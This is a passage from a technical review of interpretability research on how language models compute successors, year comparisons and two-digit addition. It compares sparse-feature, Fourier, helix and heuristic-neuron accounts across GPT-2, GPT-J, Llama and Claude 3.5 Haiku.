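For the next tests, Gould and colleagues took the most common feature of each group and averaged it over 100 training runs, which gave ten directions, $d_0$ to $d_9$. Averaging filters out variation between runs, so the tests concern directions that SAEs tend to find and are weaker evidence about how cleanly any one trained SAE contains them. Multiplying $d_3$ by $W_U W_{OV}$ gives the logits the head would write for this feature alone. These logits are high for 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the other nine directions follow the same pattern.

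### Controls and failures

To check that the ten directions were not an artefact of the SAE, Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a number's value modulo 10 from $x_t$. Its weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the SAE directions. Without further training, it also classified 94 of 102 other tokens correctly, including number words, months and Roman numerals. As another check, they switched off the neurons of the first MLP layer one at a time and examined the 16 that mattered most for predicting the successor. Many of these neurons' responses spiked at regular intervals along the number line, most often every ten numbers.

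They also trained classifiers for the other moduli from 2 to 25. On held-out numbers, modulus 10 tied with 2, 4, 5 and 20 for the highest accuracy. A number's final digit determines its values modulo 2 and 5, but its values modulo 4 and 20 also depend on whether the tens digit is odd or even, so the classifiers recovered some information about the tens digit just as accurately.

None of this shows whether the model stores the final digit as ten labels or as points on a circle. A matrix can move every digit to the next one in either case, by mapping each of ten separate directions to the next or by rotating the circle 36°. As described above, an SAE could also produce the same ten features in both cases.

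The most direct test edits the number itself. For "fifth", it removes the component along $d_5$ and adds an equally large one along $d_7$:

$$x' = x - k\,d_5 + k\,d_7, \qquad k = x \cdot d_5$$

The head now favours "eighth", as expected if these features encode the position in the list. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits gave the right successor in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, where $k$ had to be twice as large.

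When the new digit was smaller, the edits worked much less well. Two-thirds of such edits to numbers in the twenties gave an answer ten too high. Similarly, changing the final digit of 35 to 3 should give an answer in the thirties but gives one in the forties. The head scores numbers above the correct successor higher than numbers below it, but the ten features alone do not show this bias. They raise the scores of candidates in the thirties and forties alike, and the rest of the vector shifts the result towards the higher ones. Gould and colleagues inferred that the head also uses numeric information that their features leave out.

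The features also failed to steer days of the week and letters. Weekdays may have their own structure, such as the seven-point circle described above, instead of sharing one with numbers. The modulus-7 classifier, trained on numbers, got none of the weekdays right.

In a supervised experiment in the same paper, Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps to split $x_t$ into a position in a list and the kind of list. When they combined the position from "III" with the kind from "Monday", a decoder read the result as "Wednesday". The decoder was always right on held-out pairs from the lists used in training. Given the combined vectors, the head produced the correct successor in 90% of those cases, but in only 12.5% for Roman numerals, which the maps had not seen in training. The head evidently responded to parts of the vector that the decoder ignored, so accurate decoding may not show what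 the head uses.

All the edits went through the head's matrix alone, so they don't show what the full model would output. On randomly chosen text, predicting successors accounted for a little over a third of the head's loss reduction, and completing acronyms accounted for part of the rest.

### Finding a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next two digits should be greater than 32. If $s$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of the end year $y$, their main score is

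$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

It reaches 100% when all the probability is on later years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the responsible parts by changing the start year to 1701 and letting the change reach the output along one path at a time, a restricted form of interchange intervention. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, and the score falls. They found that several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after the start year. MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of them, and MLP 8 works mainly through the later three MLPs. When these parts received the true start year and nearly everything else received 01, the score was 72.7%. With the inputs swapped, it was −36.6%.

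No single neuron can make the comparison, because its activation only scales a fixed set of scores for the end years, and the cutoff has to move with the start year, for example from 32 to 60. Several neurons with different scores can together produce a moving cutoff. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons added up to a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 of the 3,072 gave a sharper one.

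This circuit is a less complete standard of comparison than the network for modular addition. Hanna and colleagues could not establish which representation of the start year the MLPs read. The years lay in order around a curve in the MLPs' input, but removing the dimensions of that curve had little effect. Even after they erased all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output, the score was 64.7%. They also did not find out whether the MLPs apply a general rule or a memorised table. The circuit does not compare numbers in a fully general way, because it also raises the probability of later years in "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where an earlier year is correct.

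### Transcoder features against neurons

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues analysed the same task with transcoders. They traced one prompt backwards from the answer to features in MLP 10, and from there to head 1 in layer 9. MLP 10 and this head are both part of the earlier circuit. They then ran the prompt with each of the 100 two-digit start years. The three MLP 10 features whose activations varied most each responded to start years in a certain range, raised the output scores of later years and lowered those of earlier years.

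To check what these features respond to, Dunefsky and colleagues used the weights to calculate, independently of any prompt, which features of the first layer's transcoder connect most strongly to them through head 1 in layer 9. The tokens that most activate those first-layer features included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

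To compare features with neurons, they ranked the transcoder's features and the neurons of MLP 10 by how much their activations varied over the prompts. They kept the top $k$ of one kind, set the others to zero and measured the probability difference. With fewer than about 24 kept, the features did better. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, which took many more neurons. At the 24th feature, the transcoder's performance fell sharply, and it no longer did better than the neurons. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original model.

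The 24th feature raises the logits of all the end years about equally, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop. But adding the same amount to every year's logit leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, so this can't be the whole explanation. The feature may cause the drop indirectly, through MLP 11 or through the normalisation step before the output matrix, where one large contribution makes all the others smaller.

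Two details of the comparison make the features' lead over neurons hard to interpret. A model that always answered 99 would get a nearly perfect probability difference, so a high score doesn't require a cutoff in the right place. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues had also measured the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it, but the comparison of features and neurons did not use this measure. Ranking by variance also misses neurons that are equally active for every start year. Such a neuron may matter a great deal, since the fourth most important neuron in the earlier study makes late years more likely whatever the start year. Ranking by effect on the answer might have narrowed the gap.

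Still, the features match the known circuit in where the comparison happens and in its inputs and outputs, and they describe it in fewer parts, but the match covers only one kind of sentence. The transcoder learned to reproduce MLP 10 on general text, where the 24th feature presumably helps reconstruct part of the layer's output. An account based on only the first 23 features omits that part, along with whatever the transcoder misses. The account of the successor head has a similar gap, since the final digit explains many of the head's steps but not its preference for larger numbers.

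### Cross-layer transcoders on one prompt

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later study by the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, and an average of 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which the model's prediction stays the same when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs.

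Goodfire drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, it selected the 16 features with the largest direct effect, 160 in all before removing duplicates. It then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and calculated which end years each feature raised. These are some of the clearest examples, which Goodfire chose by hand:

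| Feature | Start years with an effect | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear dependence | mainly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | the same low range |
| 399423 | odd | even |
| 475549 | mostly ending in 1 | ending in 2 |

Feature 461858 is similar to the range features of Dunefsky and colleagues. Feature 402486 works against the task, although it ranked 14th of 137 for one of the answers. Feature 475549 resembles the successor features in that a 1 in the start year leads to a 2 in the answer. Some features also respond to more than numbers. In ordinary text, feature 399423 is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

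Goodfire was surprised that some of the most influential features hardly depend on the start year, unlike the three neurons it used for comparison. But the neuron that always raises late years behaves much like these features, and Hanna and colleagues report that many neurons in MLP 10 make a nearly constant contribution. The narrow features may rank highly because of the choice of prompt. A feature that has an effect only for 11 can rank highly when the start year is 1711, but it would rank low in an average over all start years. Goodfire makes the same point about relying on a single prompt.

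The evidence is also weaker than in the earlier studies because the effects on the logits were only calculated, not tested with ablations. The calculation adds up everything a feature writes to later layers and ignores how those layers respond. In several cases, the calculated effects don't match the text on which the feature is most active. For example, feature 349410 is active in ordinary text before various numbers below 30, not only after an 11.

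Narrow features like this one look like entries in a memorised table, one of the possibilities that Hanna and colleagues left open. They could equally be a product of the dictionary, like the ten digit labels for the circle above. Ablating the features would not distinguish these explanations. Comparing their encoders and decoders with the weights of the neurons in the same layer might, but Goodfire did not do this.

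## Two-digit addition in open models, studied without dictionaries

Several groups have studied how open models add ordinary numbers by examining their neurons and activations directly. We can compare sparse features with their accounts, but the accounts differ. One is that the models add waves or angles, and another is that they combine many unrelated rules of thumb. All the pre-trained models in these experiments read a number such as 36 or 108 as a single token, so the input does not separate the digits.

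### Fast and slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of held-out sums right. To follow the calculation, they applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

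Zhou and colleagues also applied the matrix to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15+93=108, some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers. To separate these effects, they wrote the logits of the number tokens as a sum of waves with periods of 520, 520/2, 520/3 and so on. They called waves with periods above about 10 low-frequency and the rest high-frequency. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

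A slow wave that peaks at 108 is almost as high at 107 and 109, so it gives only the rough size of the answer. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 107 but not from 106. The model therefore needs both, and the ablations confirm this. Zhou and colleagues removed one kind of wave from the outputs of all attention layers, all MLPs, or both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
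|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 78.4% correct | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLPs produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. When fast waves were removed from attention, the answers were off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out its remainders. The claim about attention is less secure. Removing fast waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 points when attention still supplies them, but by 51 points when it doesn't. The MLPs evidently supply fast waves too, and attention compensates when theirs are removed. An attention head could also copy a remainder that an earlier MLP had computed.

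Fine-tuning might have created this mechanism, so Zhou and colleagues also tested two open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), prompting each with four worked examples. They found the same short periods, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. These error patterns are weaker evidence than the ablations, since other mechanisms could produce them.

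### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how models represent the numbers they are adding. They tested three models, none of them fine-tuned, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They approximated the activation on the token for $a$ by

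$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix $C$. As $a$ increases, the point moves along a line and around four circles at once, hence the name helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from peaks in GPT-J's activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 because its wave was also large and because we write numbers in base 10. The peaks alone would be shaky evidence, since the one at period 2 was there when they analysed 360 numbers and missing when they analysed 361.

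To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation on that number with the helix point for $a$, and measured how much the logit of $a+b$ rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The first nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so most of the useful information is periodic.

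A test that replaces one number with another would also succeed if the numbers were 100 unrelated labels, as with the weekdays earlier. The evidence for a helix comes from the controls. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted $C$ on 80% of the numbers, it still worked for the other 20%, which it could not do if each number had an unrelated direction. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the effect disappeared. The activation contains more than the helix, however. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the right logit by 5.16, while the principal components raised it by 6.65.

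Their proposal for how GPT-J adds is a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition:

1. The tokens for $a$ and $b$ each hold a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits, with help from a few heads.

At the last position, a nine-term helix for $a+b$ outperformed 27 principal components in some layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also selected the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and held the others at their average, and the model still answered 80% of prompts correctly. They then modelled the total input to each selected neuron as a sum of lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With these inputs substituted for the real ones, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance. The neurons relied mainly on terms in $a$ and $b$ in layers up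 to 18 and on terms in $a+b$ in later layers, which fits the division of labour between layers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes the products, such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, needed to rotate one angle by another in the middle of step 3. Calling the algorithm Clock is therefore partly a guess. GPT-J would also have a helix for each operand and one for the total if its MLPs used something like the Pizza algorithm, which, as Zhong and colleagues point out, needs only absolute values.

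The account is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three. A helix fits its representations of the operands well, but the fitted helix for $a+b$ has less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the reason is its gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two values computed from the residual stream. These neurons could form products more directly than GPT-J's, but they could also support quite different methods.

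In GPT-J, the positions of the numbers 0 to 99 fit a line almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding along this line is much less accurate than the model itself. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions on the line and picked the nearest number, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. Circles can help because a small error on the line can turn 95 into 94, while those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

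### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a different account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B do arithmetic. They argue that many neurons each detect a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it, and that the model picks the correct answer because it fits the most patterns. In their account, the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

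They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and numbers up to 300. A classifier could read the answer only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, so they focused on the MLPs at that position in those layers. They found the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers by replacing one neuron's activation at a time with its value from another prompt. The circuit still worked well when they held the other neurons in these layers at their average activations.

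Next, they compared each neuron with a list of rules:

- an operand or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- an operand or the result has a certain remainder, such as 2 modulo 5
- its digits match a pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the ones place
- the two operands are equal

To test whether a neuron implements a rule that covers $k$ prompts, they took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron was most active. For rules that directly promote a result, they first weighted each activation by the logit that the neuron gives to the correct answer. They counted the neuron as implementing the rule if at least 60% of the selected prompts obeyed it. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

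Chance overlap makes that figure less impressive. "The first operand is even" is true of half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50%. The list also contains hundreds of rules, so every neuron has many chances to match one.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell more on prompts that fit the rule. They attribute the incomplete drop to the other rules that still support each answer. So in a second experiment they took one prompt at a time and removed the neurons that best matched any of its rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to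 zero at every stage of training they tested.

These experiments show that a person can predict from the rules which neurons a given sum depends on, but not that the rules are independent of each other. If ten neurons were all parts of one wave, each peaking at a different last digit, removing those that peak near the correct digit would also do the most damage.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model sometimes fails. Prompts with wrong answers had, on average, more matching neurons than prompts with right answers, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. But the combined contribution of those neurons to the correct logit was slightly lower. A list of matching rules leaves out how strongly the neurons contribute, which also matters.

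### Working out 36 + 59

The sum 36+59=95 has a carry, which makes it a useful example. On the helix account, the model turns each operand into an angle on four circles and adds the angles, dropping full turns:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the total | Answers at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
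| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 gives a position near 95. That position already includes the carried ten, so there is no separate carry step.

Under the heuristics account, suppose five neurons respond to this sum. Three detect totals of 70–99, 80–109 and 90–119, one detects totals ending in 5, and one detects multiples of 5. Each neuron adds one point to the score of every answer that fits its rule. For comparison, suppose each wave of period $T$ adds $\cos(2\pi(95-c)/T)$ to the score of candidate answer $c$. The rules and equal weights are illustrative, not measured.

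| Candidate | Score from four waves | Score from five rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 85 | 3.81 | 4 |
| 105 | 3.81 | 4 |
| 94 | 1.12 | 3 |
| 90 | −0.05 | 4 |
| 195 | 4.00 | 2 |

The waves cannot distinguish 95 from 195, because adding 100 makes a whole number of turns on all four circles. The line in the helix or a wave with a longer period could distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons write a wave with period 200.

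In both columns, 85 and 105 come close to the right answer. This matches GPT-J's errors, since 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the ones digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. They attribute the errors to the readout, where a strong wave with period 10 also boosts nearby numbers that differ from the right answer by a multiple of 10.

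The two columns differ most at 90, but adding a sixth rule for odd totals would remove much of the difference. A flexible enough set of rules can imitate the waves, so we can't tell which account is correct from either the right answer or the typical error.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Suppose a neuron is active whenever the total ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark might find a wave with period 10 in it. Both can be right, because Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each neuron's nonlinearity, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the activation that comes out. As the earlier formula for digit labels shows, a threshold can turn a pure wave into a clean rule by removing everything except the peak.

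The neuron would pass the 60% test even with a lower threshold. If its activation is the positive half of a wave that peaks at 5, the 10% of prompts with the highest activation are exactly those whose total ends in 5. A slow wave can similarly be mistaken for a range rule, since it is high over one continuous range of totals.

Researchers' labels reflect this overlap. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists Zhou and colleagues' findings as evidence for heuristics and the helix as evidence for an algorithm, though both describe waves with nearly the same periods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) connects the descriptions more explicitly, in networks that add modulo 59. In these networks, a neuron with frequency 15 has a period of 59/15, or about 3.93. If it is strongly active at $a$, it is also strongly active at $a+4$ and $a-4$,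 so it approximates a remainder rule modulo 4. The paper describes the network as combining such approximate remainders, much as a number can be identified from its exact remainders using the Chinese remainder theorem.

The accounts still make different predictions, and some observations could separate them.

A wave and a strict rule differ in how they treat answers that end in other digits. A wave that peaks at 5 gives answers ending in 4 or 6 about 81% of the full boost and suppresses those ending in 0 most, while a strict rule treats the other nine digits alike. The evidence is mixed. In GPT-J, a neuron's contributions to the logits often have the same main period as its input, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not fit them well with simple waves. One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues assign to totals ending in 64 boosts 163, 363 and 63 about as much as 164 and 464, which is more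 wave-like than a strict rule would predict.

The list of periods also counts against exact last-digit rules. A signal that raises all answers ending in 5 equally is a sum of five waves. Those with periods 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 are equally strong, and the one with period 2 is half as strong. Zhou and colleagues report strong waves near 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, but none near 3.3. Adding rules for remainders modulo 5 and 2 would not explain why 10 is strong and 3.3 is not, because those rules strengthen only periods 5, 2.5 and 2. Looser rules that also favour the neighbouring digits, 4 and 6, would weaken 3.3 relative to 10, so the result does not count against heuristics in general.

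Groups of neurons offer a better test than single neurons. If ten neurons, one for each last digit, are parts of one wave, their output vectors lie in a single plane, and deleting that plane should disable all ten. If they are separate rules, their outputs need more dimensions, and deleting one neuron should mostly affect sums with its digit. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that 28 important neurons cluster by period and write to the matching planes, which favours shared waves in that layer.

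One could also set the angle for the last digit between the angles for 5 and 6. A wave mechanism should then favour both digits about equally, whereas separate rules with high thresholds might all stay inactive. Kantamneni and Tegmark made a related check without intervening on the model. They fitted the circle with period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, and the numbers that do end in 3 fell roughly where they belonged.

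Some rules have no short period. For example, waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 cannot pick out exactly the sums with equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues also show a neuron, important for subtraction, that they label "divisible by 8". The ten answers it raises most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16, whereas a wave with period 8 would raise 200 just as much as 192. Such neurons support their claim that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism. The helix fits are compatible with this claim, since the modelled neuron inputs recovered only about three-quarters of the performance in GPT-J, and the helix account is weaker still in Llama.

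On present evidence, the models most likely use a mixture, in which waves carry the numbers and much of the sum, and neurons with thresholds turn them into more specific patterns. But calling a neuron a heuristic or finding a helix for 95 doesn't explain how the model combined the last digits 6 and 9. A single ReLU neuron cannot detect totals ending in 5 from separate readings of the operands' last digits, as shown above for a transcoder, so its input must already contain information about the total's last digit.

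### Why different models learn the same periods

The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in models from many developers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them in the number embeddings of GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in models without attention, and in classical word embeddings. It also reports them in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Everyone who wrote the 2024 study of Fourier features also co-wrote this paper.

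A peak at period 10 doesn't show that a model can use the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored near 0 even though its peak at period 10 was larger.

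The peak measures how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit groups lie, but a classifier also needs each group to be compact. If the embeddings of 5, 15, 25 and so on are scattered widely along the directions that separate the averages, the groups overlap and the classifier fails. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can't beat chance without power at period 10 or its harmonics, but that even very large peaks don't guarantee success. This weakens any argument based only on an embedding's spectrum, but it doesn't affect the filtering experiments in GPT-2-XL, which measured accuracy.

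To find out where usable digit information comes from, they altered the training text. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, the peaks remained but the classifier did no better than chance. Moving whole sequences of numbers into unrelated texts lowered the score from 85 to 29. The score was 45 when each training sequence had at most one number, and 77 when it had at most eight. The transformer apparently learns from both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby.

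Training on arithmetic can produce the same structure, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When sums of up to nine digits are split into three-digit tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry. All the models trained on this task learned clear groups modulo 2, 5 and 10. When each number and each sum fitted into one token, the result varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. This agrees with the earlier study, in which GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on single-token addition, learned no fast waves and was often off by one. GPT-2 small got 54% right when trained the same way, and 100% when it started with frozen number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

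The number base also matters. In base 15, models trained on addition learned groups modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks landed at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues relate this to how the bases factor. Both 10 and 15 split into coprime factors, which lets a model compute the remainders separately, but 16 does not.

Models with one token per digit can learn something closer to school arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained small transformers on sums of 5 to 15 digits. The two-layer addition models classify each pair of digits by whether its total is 10 or more, which produces a carry, 8 or less, which does not, or 9, which produces a carry only if one arrives from the right. In 36+59, the pair 6 and 9 produces a carry and the pair 3 and 5 does not, so the tens digit is 3+5+1=9 and nothing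 carries into the hundreds. Most of these models exceeded 99.999% accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, a general language model, also uses one token per digit, so a helix for each token cannot be its whole method for two-digit sums.

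## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, studied with sparse features

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that explain addition in terms of dictionary features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method and uses 36+59 as a worked example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many other behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answered all the addition prompts in the study correctly. Its weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it.

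### The replacement model

The dictionary in both papers is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ of the real MLP output $y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

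JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \|d_i^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $d_i^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features.

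Writing to many layers makes the explanations shorter. The residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to read it. Single-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a CLT can represent every round with one feature. For a prompt about capital cities in an 18-layer research model, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

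The shortcut can also hide real steps. With single-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other over several layers, but the CLT showed none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the research model works that way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful in this case.

The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives the replacement model, in which errors in early layers disturb the later ones. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect in the 18-layer model, where the replacement model built from the best CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with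 less than 80% confidence.

To explain a single prompt, they build a closer copy, called the local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the denominators of its normalisation steps.
2. They replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction.
3. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the real output and the reconstruction as a constant. This constant is an error node.
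4. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values.

The copy now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This is not evidence for the features, because the error nodes would make the outputs match with any dictionary, however poor.

### The attribution graph

With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The effect of a source feature $s$ on the input of a target feature $t$ is then a single number:

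$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder direction of feature $t$, and $J_\ell$ maps vectors from the output of $s$ at layer $\ell$ to the input of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If both features are at the same token and no attention is involved, the expression reduces to the dot product of decoder and encoder from the first section, summed over layers.

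These numbers are the edge weights in the attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The weights on the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

A raw graph can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, typically a tenth of the total, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". The published diagram of 36+59 shows these supernodes and omits features that only indicate a maths problem or raise the scores of all numbers.

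Freezing attention can hide multiplication that a model uses for arithmetic. In the one-layer network for modular addition, some heads multiplied a wave in one number by a wave in the other, because their attention weights depended on the numbers. A graph with frozen attention would show such a head as a fixed linear connection, so the Haiku graph can't show whether the model does any of its addition this way.

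### Operand plots

Unlike most tasks, two-digit addition has few enough inputs that researchers can test a feature on all of them. Following the earlier work on heuristics in neurons, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99. They recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign and plotted it on a 100 × 100 grid, with one operand along each axis.

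The pattern on the grid shows what the feature responds to. A feature for one operand gives a horizontal or vertical stripe. A feature for an exact total gives a diagonal line, and one for an approximate total gives a broad diagonal band. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 gives a lattice of isolated points.

Ameisen and colleagues used these plots to correct several mistakes. From examples of ordinary text, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually followed. The two are easy to tell apart on the grid, where the total ends in 5 on 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers also found it hard to judge from text how precise a feature for approximate size was. Most features in a language model can't be plotted on such a grid, so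 their labels presumably contain similar undetected mistakes.

### The route from 36 + 59 to 95

The graph begins with features on the two operands. For each operand, some features respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. Attention carries this information to the equals sign, where the calculation splits into parallel paths.

On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call the second a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The lookup-table feature then activates features for sums that end in 5.

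The path for approximate size has the same structure, but its features represent approximate numbers. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a lookup feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a total near 92. Another path has intermediate precision. The paths feed into features for a sum whose last two digits are 95, and these features raise the score of the answer.

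The rough total and the last digit determine the answer only when combined. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, while 85 and 105 are 7 and 13 away. This works only if the rough total is less than 5 off. As in the helix account, the rough total already includes the carried ten.

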